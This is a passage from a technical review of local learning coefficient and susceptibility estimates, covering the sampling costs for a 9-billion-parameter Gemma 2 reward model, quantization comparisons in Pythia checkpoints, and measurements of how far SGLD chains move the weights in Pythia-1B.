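A Bayesian influence function is the negative covariance between the losses on two examples. Kreer and colleagues computed it between tokens in Pythia-2.8B and found strong positive correlations between the losses of related tokens, such as "She" and its French translation "elle". Classical influence functions require inverting the matrix of second derivatives, which is impossible when some directions are flat. The Bayesian version avoids the inversion by sampling, but it needs a forward pass over all the examples of interest for every draw.

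*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes the LLC as a measure of a solution's complexity and susceptibilities as the connection between the solution and the data. One set of chains could supply both, but an error in the baseline loss would shift the LLC estimate without affecting the susceptibilities, which are covariances. Useful susceptibilities are therefore not enough to show that an LLC estimate from the same chains would be accurate.

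### A reward model with 9 billion parameters

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) studies a reward model, the largest model in this literature for which a sampling cost is available. A reward model scores a language model's answers so that further training can favor the better ones. The researchers built theirs from Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and trained it on pairs of answers labeled by preference. Like many reward models, it favored long, heavily formatted answers even when they were wrong.

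Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the model's loss on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates style from correctness. They used these estimates, called susceptibilities, to reweight the pairs, then retrained the model from its original starting point. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard questions, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy questions, where the right answer does. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

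This is good evidence that samples from a 9-billion-parameter model can contain usable information about its training data, but weaker evidence that the sampler reached the intended distribution. Wang, Donoway and Murfet acknowledge that theory gives little control over whether it does. They also chose the direction and strength of the reweighting after a sweep, and the changes were too large for the first-order formula to guarantee the result.

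The susceptibility estimates took approximately 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200, a newer GPU than the H200. Most of that computation probably went into evaluating training pairs, so a single LLC estimate at 9 billion parameters should take less. Wang, Donoway and Murfet ran four chains with 100 draws each and 30 steps between draws. That makes 12,000 steps on minibatches of 16, or 192,000 pairs. Evaluating all 74,508 training pairs at each of the 400 draws required about 29.8 million more forward passes on pairs.

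A sampling step takes about three times as much computation per pair as a forward pass. The sampler would then account for only about 2% of the computation, or about 40 GPU-hours. An LLC estimate could use the losses from the sampler, so the only additional passes it would need are those for a baseline. Even at 40 GPU-hours, the chains would be 30 times as long as those for Pythia-6.9B, though with a smaller minibatch at each step.

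Such an estimate would not be comparable with the Pythia values. With the reward model's settings, $n\beta=300$ and $\gamma=50{,}000$, the soft count's threshold is a curvature of about 167, compared with 10 for Pythia. The loss also differs, since it measures preferences between whole answers instead of next-token predictions.

### Model sizes so far

When Ji and colleagues reviewed earlier work, the largest cases they listed were Pythia-6.9B and the 9-billion-parameter reward model. The main steps in scale are:

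| Date | Work | Model sampled | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Furman and Lau | Deep linear networks, up to 100 million parameters | LLC |
| January 2025 | Carroll and colleagues | Two-layer transformers, 2.65 million | LLC across training |
| September 2025 | Kreer and colleagues | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Bayesian influence functions |
| October 2025 | Urdshals and colleagues | Pythia, 14 million to 6.9 billion | LLC across training |
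| 2026 | Ji and colleagues | Pythia, 1 billion | LLC estimates for single components |
| September 2026 | Wang, Donoway and Murfet | Gemma 2 reward model, 9 billion | Susceptibilities |

The reward-model study also used Gemma 2 27B, but only to test transfer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet retrained it with the weights they had calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model, without sampling the larger model, and accuracy on the hard questions rose by 13.6 percentage points. The same weights raised accuracy by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture. Reusing susceptibility results within a model family can therefore reduce the computation needed per model. An LLC curve can't be reused this way, because each estimate describes one particular checkpoint.

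## Testing the estimates against compression in Pythia models

Compression can stand in for the unknown true LLC because it is a different way to measure how loosely the loss constrains a model's weights. The looser the constraint, the more coarsely one should be able to round the weights without much harm to the model. Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia checkpoints to coarser and coarser grids until the loss had risen by a fixed amount, then compared the coarsest tolerable grid with the LLC estimate at the same checkpoint. The rounding involves no sampler, temperature or localization strength, so agreement between the two would be hard to dismiss as an artefact of SGLD.

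### From the volume law to bits per parameter

The comparison rests on minimum description length, which judges a model by how briefly it lets one describe data. A sender and a receiver share an architecture. The sender first transmits a parameter setting, rounded to some grid, and then the data, in a code based on that setting's predictions. A finer grid takes more bits for the parameters but fewer for the data. With $n$ examples, the best compromise is a grid that makes the predictions worse by about $1/n$ nats per example. Urdshals and colleagues prove that such a code is longer than an ideal one, built on the true distribution, by $\lambda\log n$ to leading order. This excess is the same as the penalty in the free-energy formula.

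The theorem assumes the examples are independent and the model can represent their distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues treat each full context window as one example and call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language.

The step from this idealized code to rounding the weights of a real network is less formal. Suppose each of $d$ weights is a multiple of some spacing $h$, so that a grid cell has volume $h^d$. To keep the excess loss below $\varepsilon$, the cell around $w^*$ should fit inside the set of acceptable settings. Urdshals and colleagues replace this with a requirement on volume alone. With $m=1$ and the constant dropped, it is

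$$h^d \le \varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The number of levels per weight is proportional to $1/h$, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits, so the smallest sufficient number of bits per parameter is

$$b^* \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

In a regular model $\lambda=d/2$, and halving the tolerance costs half a bit per weight. In a singular model it costs less.

A cell can have a small enough volume and still extend outside the acceptable set. For example, if $K=w_1^2$ and a second parameter $w_2$ has no effect on $K$, then $\lambda=1/2$ and $d=2$, and the formula gives an average of $\frac14\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per parameter. Assigning $\frac12\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits to $w_1$ and none to $w_2$ achieves this average. But a scheme that gives every weight the same number of levels uses as many bits for $w_2$ as for $w_1$, so it needs twice the predicted total.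 Ordinary rounding therefore gives at best an upper limit on the bits a model needs.

The dropped constant matters more. For a single direction with $K=\frac12\mu w^2$ and weights in a range of length $R$, the number of bits is

$$\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac1\varepsilon+\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{R^2\mu}{8}.$$

Only the first term depends on $\lambda$. Quadrupling the curvature $\mu$ adds one bit through the second term, although $\lambda$ stays at $1/2$. With $d$ such directions, averaging over the parameters does not shrink the second term. The volume law therefore predicts how the number of bits changes with the tolerance much more reliably than it predicts the number itself.

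### The quantization experiment

Urdshals and colleagues used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs seemed unstable there.

Rounding weights to a small set of values is called quantization. For an even number $n_q$, the scheme clips every weight to a range from $-m$ to $m$ (here the clipping limit, not the multiplicity) and rounds it to the nearest multiple of

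$$\Delta=\frac{m}{n_q/2-1}.$$

With $n_q=8$ and $m=0.06$, the spacing is 0.02 and seven values remain. A weight of 0.047 becomes 0.04, and a weight of 0.09 becomes 0.06. Reducing $m$ clips more weights but brings the values closer together, so Urdshals and colleagues searched for the $m$ that minimized the rounded model's loss. They then recorded the critical $n_q$, the smallest $n_q$ that kept the loss increase within the tolerance.

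The tolerated increase in loss was 0.5 nats, which multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by about 0.61. The curves of loss increase against $n_q$ have a knee near this value. Other tolerances gave curves of similar shape, but 0.5 nats is a large increase for a theory about the limit $\varepsilon\to0$.

Within each run, the critical $n_q$ rose with the LLC estimate, and a straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation in the fitted points ($R^2 \geq 0.98$). The fits cover only the part of each run where the relation looks linear, so the high $R^2$ values are less impressive than they would be for whole runs.

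The exclusion of the Pythia-14M checkpoint at step 90,000 is particularly unfortunate. The LLC estimate there was very large, which Urdshals and colleagues attribute to training instability, and their quantization algorithm failed. They don't say why it failed. If no reasonable number of levels kept the loss within the tolerance, this would be a striking success for the theory, since both measurements would have been abnormal at the same checkpoint. But if the search for $m$ simply broke down, the failure isn't evidence for or against the theory.

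Urdshals and colleagues present the fits as an independent check that SGLD estimates carry meaningful information about models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, complementing the ResNet18 experiments of Lau and colleagues. This description is fair, because a sampler that returned noise, or whose output depended mainly on the random seed, would not have produced such orderly curves.

### Other ways of damaging the weights

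Urdshals and colleagues repeated the comparison with several other kinds of damage, and the results are less tidy.

| Damage | Critical quantity | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding, with m chosen to minimize the loss | Number of levels | Linear over part of each run, R² of 0.98 or more |
| Rounding, with m set to the largest weight | Number of levels | Rises, but with poorer linear fits |
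| Factorizing weight matrices | Share of parameters kept | Mostly rises; flat late in the 6.9-billion-parameter run |
| Noise proportional to each weight | Noise strength | Mostly falls, as expected |
| Equal noise on all weights | Noise strength | No simple relation |
| Removing attention heads | Not computed | Curves too rugged |

Factorization replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones by dropping its smallest singular values. Urdshals and colleagues applied it to selected layers, avoiding the first, the last and any two in a row. They did not factorize the embedding matrices, which hold most of the parameters in the smallest models, so the share kept in those models is always close to 1 and the test can show little. For Pythia-6.9B, the critical share stops rising late in training while the LLC estimate continues to rise. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that 0.5 nats may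 be the wrong tolerance there, because the knee has moved to between 1 and 1.5 nats. That may be right, but it means choosing the tolerance after seeing the result.

The noise experiments are more troubling. Adding equal Gaussian noise to every weight is the simplest test of how loosely the loss constrains the weights, but the results show no clean relation to the LLC estimate. Urdshals and colleagues think the cause is probably changes in the size of the weights during training, since a fixed amount of noise matters less when the weights are larger. But growing weights should also affect the LLC estimate, through its localization term, so it is still unclear why the estimate agrees better with damage measured relative to the weights.

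Pruning is a weaker comparison because its result depends on how well a model recovers from a large change, while the LLC describes small changes without any retraining. Urdshals and colleagues removed attention heads at random by setting their weight matrices to zero, then retrained the rest for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate.

### Levels or bits

The formula predicts that the number of bits, $\log_2 n_q$, rises in proportion to $\lambda$, so the number of levels, $n_q$, should rise exponentially. Urdshals and colleagues plot the critical $n_q$ against the estimate of $\lambda$ and incorrectly describe the straight line as expected from the formula.

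Refitting the results in bits, with $\log_2 n_q$ in place of $n_q$, could give almost as good a straight line. For points spread evenly over a range in which $n_q$ doubles, a straight line fits $\log_2 n_q$ against $n_q$ with an $R^2$ of 0.99. If $n_q$ quadruples, the $R^2$ is still 0.97. The correlation still holds, but the fact that it looks linear is not evidence for the formula.

The original reading still fails even though an exponential with a very small exponent is nearly straight, because the exponent here is far too small. For an estimate of 500 in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the formula makes the number of levels only about five parts in 100 million larger than at $\lambda=0$, a difference no rounding experiment could detect.

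### Why the estimates are only in the hundreds

At a tolerance of 0.5 nats, $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)=1$, so the predicted number of bits per parameter is $\lambda/d$. An estimate of $\lambda=500$ for Pythia-6.9B gives $7\times10^{-8}$ bits per parameter, which would mean that a working language model fits in 500 bits, or 63 bytes.

In practice, models need a few bits per parameter. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) measured how much rounding damages Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using GPTQ, a widely used and more elaborate quantization method. Its fitted trend predicts that 2-bit rounding raises the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model by 0.5 nats after about 15 billion training tokens, and that 3-bit rounding does so after about 1.2 trillion. Step 90,000 of Pythia corresponds to 189 billion tokens, so a model of that size would need between 2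 and 3 bits per parameter at that step to keep the increase to 0.5 nats. The largest possible coefficient, $\lambda=d/2$, gives only half a bit per parameter at this tolerance, so most of the requirement has to come from the terms that the formula drops.

Urdshals and colleagues list the size of their estimates, the gaps in SGLD theory and the effect of temperature as unsolved problems, and the temperature explains much of the puzzle about size. Suppose the checkpoint's loss is 2 nats and every sampled model is so badly damaged that it guesses uniformly, with a loss of 10.8 nats. At $n\beta=30$, the estimate would be

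$$30\times(10.8-2)=264.$$

A confidently wrong model can have a higher loss than this, but a short chain is unlikely to reach settings where the loss is much higher. An estimate of one billion would require the chain to raise the loss by an average of 33 million nats. So at this temperature, estimates for language models can hardly rise above the hundreds, whether the model has 14 million parameters or 6.9 billion. They are not evidence that the loss constrains only a few hundred directions in a large model.

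The same arithmetic shows that the two measurements cover different scales of the loss landscape. Rounding stops when the loss has risen by 0.5 nats. At $n\beta=30$, that rise would give an estimate of only 15. If $\lambda$ is 1% of 6.9 billion, $n\beta$ would have to be about 138 million for typical draws to stay within 0.5 nats.

Comparisons between models fail for the same reason. If estimates stay in the hundreds while the parameter count $d$ grows 43-fold, from 160 million to 6.9 billion, the predicted bits per parameter should fall by a similar factor. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* reports a trend that implies a fall of only about 14% for the same number of training tokens. So compression can, at most, support the relative values of estimates within one training run.

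### Training time as a rival explanation

Even within one run, training step seriously confounds the comparison. Urdshals and colleagues also plot the critical $n_q$ against training step, and the curves look much like those against the LLC. They expect this, since the LLC estimate increases with training step. Any other quantity that grows steadily over training would also correlate well with the critical $n_q$.

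How well can be worked out from a formula that contains no LLC. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* fits the loss increase in Pythia checkpoints as

$$\Delta L = 0.017\,\frac{D^{0.5251}}{N^{0.2261}\,P^{5.4967}},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $N$ the number of parameters outside the embeddings and $P$ the number of bits per weight. Fixing $\Delta L$ at 0.5 and solving for $P$ gives about 1.8 bits for Pythia-6.9B at step 2,000 and 2.5 bits at step 90,000. If one takes five checkpoints spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between these steps and plots the implied number of levels, $2^P$, against the logarithm of the step, a straight line fits with an $R^2$ of 0.98. So the logarithm of the training step, which contains no information about the loss landscape, could achieve the same fit as the LLC.

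*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) also finds that rounding does more damage to models trained on more data, and less to larger models. Its formula has a different dependence on the number of bits:

$$\Delta L = C\,\frac{D^{a}}{N^{b}}\,e^{-P/g},$$

with positive fitted constants $C$, $a$, $b$ and $g$. Solving for the bits at a tolerance $\varepsilon$ gives

$$P = g\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon + a\log D - b\log N+\log C\right).$$

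In this fit, the required bits rise linearly with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, as the volume law predicts. But the coefficient of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which the volume law identifies with $\lambda/d$ up to a change of logarithm, does not depend on the amount of training. More data raises the required bits only through the offset. Taken literally, this fit would mean that models become harder to compress during training without any rise in $\lambda$. The power law in the other study conflicts with this, because under it each halving of the tolerance takes more extra bits the longer a model has trained. Neither study was designed to measure this coefficient, and it is not clear enough which form is correct to determine whether $\lambda$ rises during training.

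General sharpening is another possible explanation. For a quadratic loss with curvatures $\mu_i$, independent rounding errors spread evenly over a cell of width $\Delta$ raise the loss by an average of $\frac{\Delta^2}{24}\sum_i\mu_i$. Under strong enough localization, the LLC estimate is proportional to the same sum, so greater curvature would raise both the estimate and the loss from rounding. Sharpening cannot be the whole explanation, because equal noise on all weights also raises the loss in proportion to this sum and so should have shown the clearest relation to the LLC estimate. The quadratic approximation is also only rough at losses of 0.5 nats and above.

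Models may become harder to compress because the learning rate, the size of the optimizer's steps, falls during training, rather than because they train on more tokens. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that both scaling studies overlooked the learning rate. Developers usually lower it as training proceeds, so a checkpoint with more tokens typically has a lower learning rate. The developers of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, instead kept the rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens before lowering it. The error from 4-bit rounding rose early, stayed roughly level for most of that period, and increased sharply once the rate began to fall.

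Pythia's learning rate followed a cosine schedule and was less than half its peak by step 90,000. The LLC estimate and the number of training tokens therefore both rise as the learning rate falls over the checkpoints that Urdshals and colleagues used.

### What would separate them

A better test would compare models in which these quantities do not change together. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues have already trained suitable models, varying the token budget, learning rate, schedule and weight decay one at a time. In one experiment, they trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on up to 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, and branched off shorter runs, lowering the rate after 12, 28, 46, 64 or 82 billion tokens. The finished models all had similar rounding errors despite very different amounts of training.

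If the LLC estimate tracks compressibility, it should be similar for all these finished models and should jump in each branch as the learning rate falls. If it instead keeps rising with the token count, the Pythia correlation was probably a by-product of training time. The models are all the same size, so one could use the same sampler settings for all of them. An estimate with 200-step chains would take about ten minutes on an H200, based on scaling down the compute time for Pythia-6.9B.

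Averaged models offer a second comparison. The developers of OLMo 2, another open model family, made their final 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter models by averaging the weights of several runs that differed only in their last phase. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that each average tolerated rounding better than any of the models averaged, so its LLC estimate should be lower too. The researchers also link better tolerance to flatter minima. In both comparisons, the estimate would therefore have to predict compressibility better than a plain measure of curvature does, or there would be little reason to run the sampler.

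A third test needs no new training runs, because Urdshals and colleagues already have critical values of $n_q$ at several tolerances for each checkpoint. The volume law ties $\lambda/d$ to the increase in $\log_2 n_q$ when the tolerance is halved, and the unknown constant cancels out of this increase. If the increase grew over training in step with the LLC estimate, that would be much more specific evidence for the theory than a rise in $n_q$ at one fixed tolerance, although uniform rounding would still overstate the bits a model needs.

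## Checking that the samples stay near the trained model

An LLC estimate describes the neighborhood of a checkpoint only if the sampled models still make roughly the same predictions as the checkpoint. The rounding experiments stopped when the loss had risen by 0.5 nats, and a model with that increase still predicts text fairly well. The models that SGLD samples may be far worse. A loss trace that levels off doesn't rule this out, because a chain can level off at a loss where the model no longer predicts anything useful.

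### Two quick tests

Anyone who runs a chain can compare how far it moved the weights with how large the weights are. For a weight matrix $W^*$ at the checkpoint and its sampled version $W$, compute

$$D=\frac{\lVert W-W^*\rVert}{\lVert W^*\rVert},$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. $D$ is the typical change in an entry, measured in units of the matrix's root-mean-square (RMS), the typical size of its entries. At $D=1$ the sampler has added as much noise as there was weight. At $D=3$ the original weights make up only a tenth of the sampled matrix's squared norm.

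For plain SGLD, one can predict $D$ fairly well before running anything. In a direction that the data hardly constrain, only the noise and the localization act, and after $t$ small steps a weight's displacement has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-e^{-\epsilon\gamma t}}{\gamma}}.$$

Nearly all directions in a billion-parameter model are of this kind at the usual settings, so dividing by the RMS predicts $D$ well.

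The second test doesn't require access to the chain. Dividing a published estimate $\hat\lambda$ by the $n\beta$ used to compute it gives the mean increase in loss from the trained model to the sampled models.

Both tests can mislead. A chain may move far along a valley floor without changing the model's predictions, so a large $D$ is a warning but not proof of damage. A small increase in loss doesn't rule out damage either, because a chain can change the model a lot while lowering its loss on the few texts used for sampling. Measuring the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the checkpoint's predictions to the sampled model's, on text that the chain has not used, would avoid both errors and requires only forward passes.

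*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* instead divides the displacement by the width that the localization allows. In its audit of a small network, this ratio stayed close to one, which is evidence that the chains fill the permitted region. The region itself may still be much too wide, so the paper recommends reporting the width and checking that the curve over training keeps its shape across a range of widths. Making the region as narrow as possible doesn't solve the problem, because the pull toward the checkpoint and the local slope of the loss then dominate the estimate.

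### The loss increase in the Pythia estimates

Urdshals and colleagues use $n\beta=30$, so an estimate of 100 means that the loss rises by 3.3 nats on average. They define the loss as the usual cross-entropy per token. If they had summed it over each sequence of 2,048 tokens, the same rise would be only 0.0016 nats per token, and the sampled models would be nearly identical to the checkpoint.

A loss increase of 3.3 nats per token makes the typical probability of the correct token about 28 times smaller. An estimate of 200 implies an increase of 6.7 nats, which makes that probability nearly 800 times smaller. If the checkpoint's loss is 2 nats, the sampled models have an average loss of 5.3 nats in the first case and 8.7 in the second, compared with 10.8 for uniform guessing. These figures are calculated, because Urdshals and colleagues do not report the sampled models' losses.

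At $n\beta=30$, the mean rise in loss is below 0.1 nats only if the estimate is below 3. If the estimate is in the hundreds at this inverse temperature, the sampled models cannot mostly predict like the checkpoint, however well the sampler works.

### Displacements measured in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues measured both quantities directly in Pythia-1B. They computed the loss on a bracket-matching task, in which the model reads strings of nested brackets and is scored only where the next token is a closing bracket. They tested five components (four attention heads and one feed-forward block) and the full model, each at training steps 0, 2,000, 32,000 and 143,000, for 24 conditions. They ran two chains of 160 steps in each condition.

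They also defined a region around the checkpoint. A sampled model is inside it if its predictions differ from the checkpoint's by at most 0.02 nats of KL divergence, its loss differs by at most 0.1 nats, its accuracy differs by at most two percentage points, and no weight matrix has moved by more than half its RMS. The limits on predictions apply to the closing brackets and to all positions, and the model must also meet them when its displacement from the checkpoint is reduced to a half and to a quarter.

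For the main runs they used $\gamma=100$ and $n\beta=636$, which is $n/\log n$ for the 5,475 scored positions, and repeated them at $n\beta=1{,}700$. They describe these as the standard settings of DevInterp, the library by van Wingerden and colleagues. They also tested the much lower values of $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ from their earlier sweep over all components, and one setting with extremely strong localization.

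| Settings | Median displacement (RMS) | Chains ending inside the region | Median KL divergence (nats) | Full-model loss at the last checkpoint (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nβ = 636, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.56 | 0.81 |
| nβ = 636, ε = 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.20 | 3.42 |
| nβ = 1,700, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| nβ = 1,700, ε = 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.53 | 7.24 |
| Their own sweep, nβ = 1.77 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 3.28 | 10.56 |
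| γ = 10⁶, ε = 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 0.00016 | 1.41 |

The checkpoint's own loss in the last column is 1.38 nats. Not one chain at the standard settings ended inside the region.

The displacement is the same at both inverse temperatures, which suggests that the noise causes nearly all of it. The formula for unconstrained directions supports this. With $\gamma=100$ and 160 steps, it gives standard deviations of 0.0385 and 0.0893 at the two step sizes, and their ratio of 2.32 matches that of the measured medians. One could therefore have predicted the failure of these chains from their settings alone.

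In the first and third rows, the full model's loss is below the checkpoint's. The gradient term was strong enough to fine-tune the model on the bracket strings while the noise moved it away from the checkpoint, so the loss fell even though the predictions changed by at least 1.56 nats in the median condition. The LLC estimate was negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions, with medians of −172 and −544 at the smaller step size. At the larger step size, the full model and the feed-forward block diverged.

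Their own sweep failed in the opposite way. Its $n\beta$ was so low that the loss rose from 1.38 to 10.56 nats, close to the loss from uniform guessing. The estimate is still only about 5.5, because the sweep averages the loss over all positions, of which only about a third are scored, and multiplies the increase by an $n\beta$ of just 1.77. An estimate can indicate whether the samples stayed near the trained model only after one divides it by $n\beta$ and checks how the loss was averaged.

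Ji and colleagues repeated these chains with identical noise but without the loss gradient, and the full model's loss reached 11.59 nats instead of 10.56. The noise was therefore more than enough to cause the whole rise, and the gradient reduced it by about one nat. The gradient had this measurable effect even though it was about 100,000 times smaller than the noise in a typical step. The noise is spread over a huge number of directions that barely affect the loss, while the gradient points along the few that do and keeps a consistent direction from step to step.

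### Why stronger localization alone does not help

To hold the displacement at 0.05 RMS, Ji and colleagues calculate that $\gamma$ must be about 700,000. An unconstrained weight then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt\gamma\approx0.0012$, which implies a typical weight of about 0.024. (The medians in the table are higher than this weight size would give, probably because half of the conditions come from steps 0 and 2,000, when the weights are smaller. For weights of 0.024, the standard settings give 1.6 and 3.7 RMS, which is still far outside the region.)

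At such a $\gamma$, the pull toward the checkpoint overwhelms the gradient of the loss. The chain then samples the prior, here Gaussian noise around the checkpoint, regardless of the data. This noise still raises the loss a little, so the estimate is nonzero, but it measures only total curvature.

This conclusion depends on keeping $n\beta$ in the hundreds or low thousands. Raising $n\beta$ along with $\gamma$ restores the data's influence on the samples. Ji and colleagues tried this with a more exact sampler that computes full gradients and accepts or rejects each step. They tested seven components, six checkpoints, three widths and values of $n\beta$ from 100 to one million, with four chains of 1,024 retained draws for every target. In 405 of 630 comparisons between the real loss and its quadratic approximation, the chains for both passed the convergence tests. Most failures came at $n\beta$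 of 100,000 or more, where the steepest directions force the sampler to take small steps, so it moves too slowly along the others. The rest came mainly from feed-forward blocks at the largest width, where the draws left the region.

### Confined draws and importance weights

For their main measurements, Ji and colleagues draw Gaussian displacements directly instead of running a chain. They perturb one component at a time and express each of its weight matrices in units of the matrix's RMS at the final checkpoint, so that a given displacement is the same change of weights throughout training. The displacements have a chosen standard deviation $r$, which corresponds to $\gamma=1/r^2$ in these units. The loss is the KL divergence $K$ from the checkpoint's predictions.

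Each draw receives a weight that corrects for the missing influence of the data. Draws outside the region get zero, and a draw with divergence $K_i$ inside it gets $a_i=e^{-n\beta K_i}$. The estimate is then

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\frac{\sum_i a_iK_i}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

With $n\beta=1{,}000$, for example, a draw that raises the loss by 0.001 nats has a weight of 0.37, and one that raises it by 0.002 nats has a weight of 0.14. This method, called importance weighting, has no step size or burn-in, and its draws can't drift away from the checkpoint.

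At $r=0.025$, all 256 draws stayed inside the region for 99.96% of the 5,082 combinations of component and checkpoint. This share fell to 98.3% at $r=0.05$, 88.5% at $r=0.1$ and 52% at $r=0.2$. So the safe distance for a single component of Pythia-1B is roughly a tenth of the typical weight, many times smaller than the displacements in the SGLD runs.

The method fails when $n\beta$ is high. In millions of dimensions, the random draws all have nearly the same $K$, but the target distribution is concentrated on displacements with lower $K$, which the draws almost never hit. A handful of draws then gets all the weight. Ji and colleagues discard the settings where this happens, which leaves 55% of them. In the remaining settings, the weighted distribution is still close to the prior, so the estimates mostly reflect total curvature.

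### The Fisher spectrum

To reach higher inverse temperatures, Ji and colleagues turn to the soft count from the quadratic case, which needs only the curvatures $\mu_i$ of the Fisher information and no sampling. But a feed-forward block of Pythia-1B has 33.6 million parameters, so its Fisher matrix has about $10^{15}$ entries, which is too many to store or to compute eigenvalues from.

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature avoids storing the matrix. Automatic differentiation can multiply the matrix by a vector directly. The method starts from a random vector of length one and multiplies it by the matrix 32 times, each time removing the parts that point along earlier vectors. Within the small space that these vectors span, the enormous matrix reduces to a 32-by-32 one. Its eigenvalues $\theta_k$ stand in for the full range of curvatures, and each has a weight $w_k$ that reflects how much of the starting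 vector lies along curvatures of about that size. For any function $f$ and a component with $d$ parameters, averaging over four starting vectors gives

$$\sum_i f(\mu_i)\approx\frac d4\sum_{v=1}^{4}\sum_{k=1}^{32}w_{vk}\,f(\theta_{vk}).$$

Taking $f$ to be one term of the soft count gives the estimate. Ji and colleagues did this for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. When $n\beta/\gamma$ was one million, the highest value they focus on, the results from the four starting vectors typically differed by 1.4%.

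The count keeps growing as $n\beta/\gamma$ rises. At the final checkpoint, raising $n\beta/\gamma$ from 10,000 to 100,000 typically multiplies the count by 3.9, and the next three tenfold increases multiply it by 4.0, 6.7 and 8.4. If the data sharply constrained some directions and left the rest free, the count would stop growing once it included all the constrained ones. The curvatures instead form a continuous range, so no ratio of $n\beta$ to $\gamma$ is the natural choice. This makes it difficult to estimate $\lambda$ for a large model at any finite temperature, however good the sampler.

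### How much the estimate adds to curvature

If the soft count were the whole story, the sampling machinery would be an expensive way to measure curvature. Ji and colleagues tested this by measuring what the quadratic approximation leaves out. For random displacements with standard deviation $r$, the average loss is

$$\bar K(r)=r^2A+r^4B+\dots,$$

where $A$ is half the sum of the curvatures. The odd powers vanish because a displacement and its opposite are equally likely. Comparing two widths removes the quadratic term exactly:

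$$\bar K(r)-4\bar K(r/2)\approx\tfrac34\,r^4B.$$

This isolates the quartic coefficient $B$. The quadratic approximation omits about 0.04% of the average loss at $r=0.025$, 0.65% at $r=0.1$ and 2.5% at $r=0.2$. At $r=0.4$, where many draws have left the region, it omits nearly 10%.

Those figures are for draws from the prior. To calculate the correction when the data has more influence, Ji and colleagues sampled directly from the Gaussian distribution implied by the quadratic loss. With $n\beta/\gamma=10{,}000$, the median correction was 0.032% of the estimate, and 90% of the corrections were below 0.33%. The calculation is less certain for some feed-forward blocks, where the expansion behind it starts to fail, but the calculated correction was at most 2.4% even there.

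The more exact sampler led to the same conclusion. At $r=0.05$, its estimates for the real loss and for the quadratic approximation agreed within 1.2% at every inverse temperature, though not all the chains converged. In a separate run on all 144 components at $r=0.1$ and $n\beta=1{,}000$, every chain passed the tests, and the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher information's total curvature. At this setting, the total curvature would therefore be enough to rank the components without sampling.

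These results show that the estimator reduces to curvature at the scales tested, but not that the true $\lambda$ is just half the number of curved directions. A direction with $K=cu^4$ contributes its full quarter to the estimate only when $n\beta\,c\,r^4$ is well above 1. In the runs with $n\beta/\gamma=10{,}000$, $n\beta r^4$ was about 1.6, and late in training even the largest components had a total $B$ of about 1 across millions of directions. Unless large terms of opposite sign cancel within $B$, hardly any single direction could have reached the point where a quartic direction can be distinguished from a flat one. These models may still have the special degeneracies that motivate singular learning theory, but at a finer resolution than anyone has reached.

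The estimates also depend on how the sampler scales its displacements across the weights. Ji and colleagues compared the estimates with the effect of setting each component's output to zero. The rank correlation was 0.64 when displacements were scaled to the size of each matrix and 0.86 when every weight received the same absolute noise, although the strength of the noise also changed. A sampled model's predictions show whether it is near the checkpoint, but the researcher still has to choose how to spread the displacement among the weights.

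### Whether the published Pythia estimates have the same problem

The measurements of Ji and colleagues do not test the Pythia curves, because Urdshals and colleagues estimated those curves with different settings from the ones that failed. Ji and colleagues used SGLD without preconditioning, moved a single component in 20 of their 24 conditions and scored only closing brackets. Urdshals and colleagues used preconditioned SGLD on whole models and ordinary text, with a lower $n\beta$ and a larger $\gamma$.

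The objection is strongest for the negative estimates. Pythia-1B was never trained to complete brackets, and at 89% of the scored positions an opening bracket would also have been legal. Since the loss counts only the positions where a closing bracket follows, a model can lower it by never predicting an opening one. The checkpoint is therefore far from a minimum of this loss, and it is unsurprising that the chains reached lower losses. A late checkpoint has much less room to lower its loss on the Pile, and the estimates there are positive.

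Sampling only one component should make the test easier to pass. Noise is added to each weight separately, so sampling the whole model disturbs every matrix by a similar amount, and the damage adds up across matrices.

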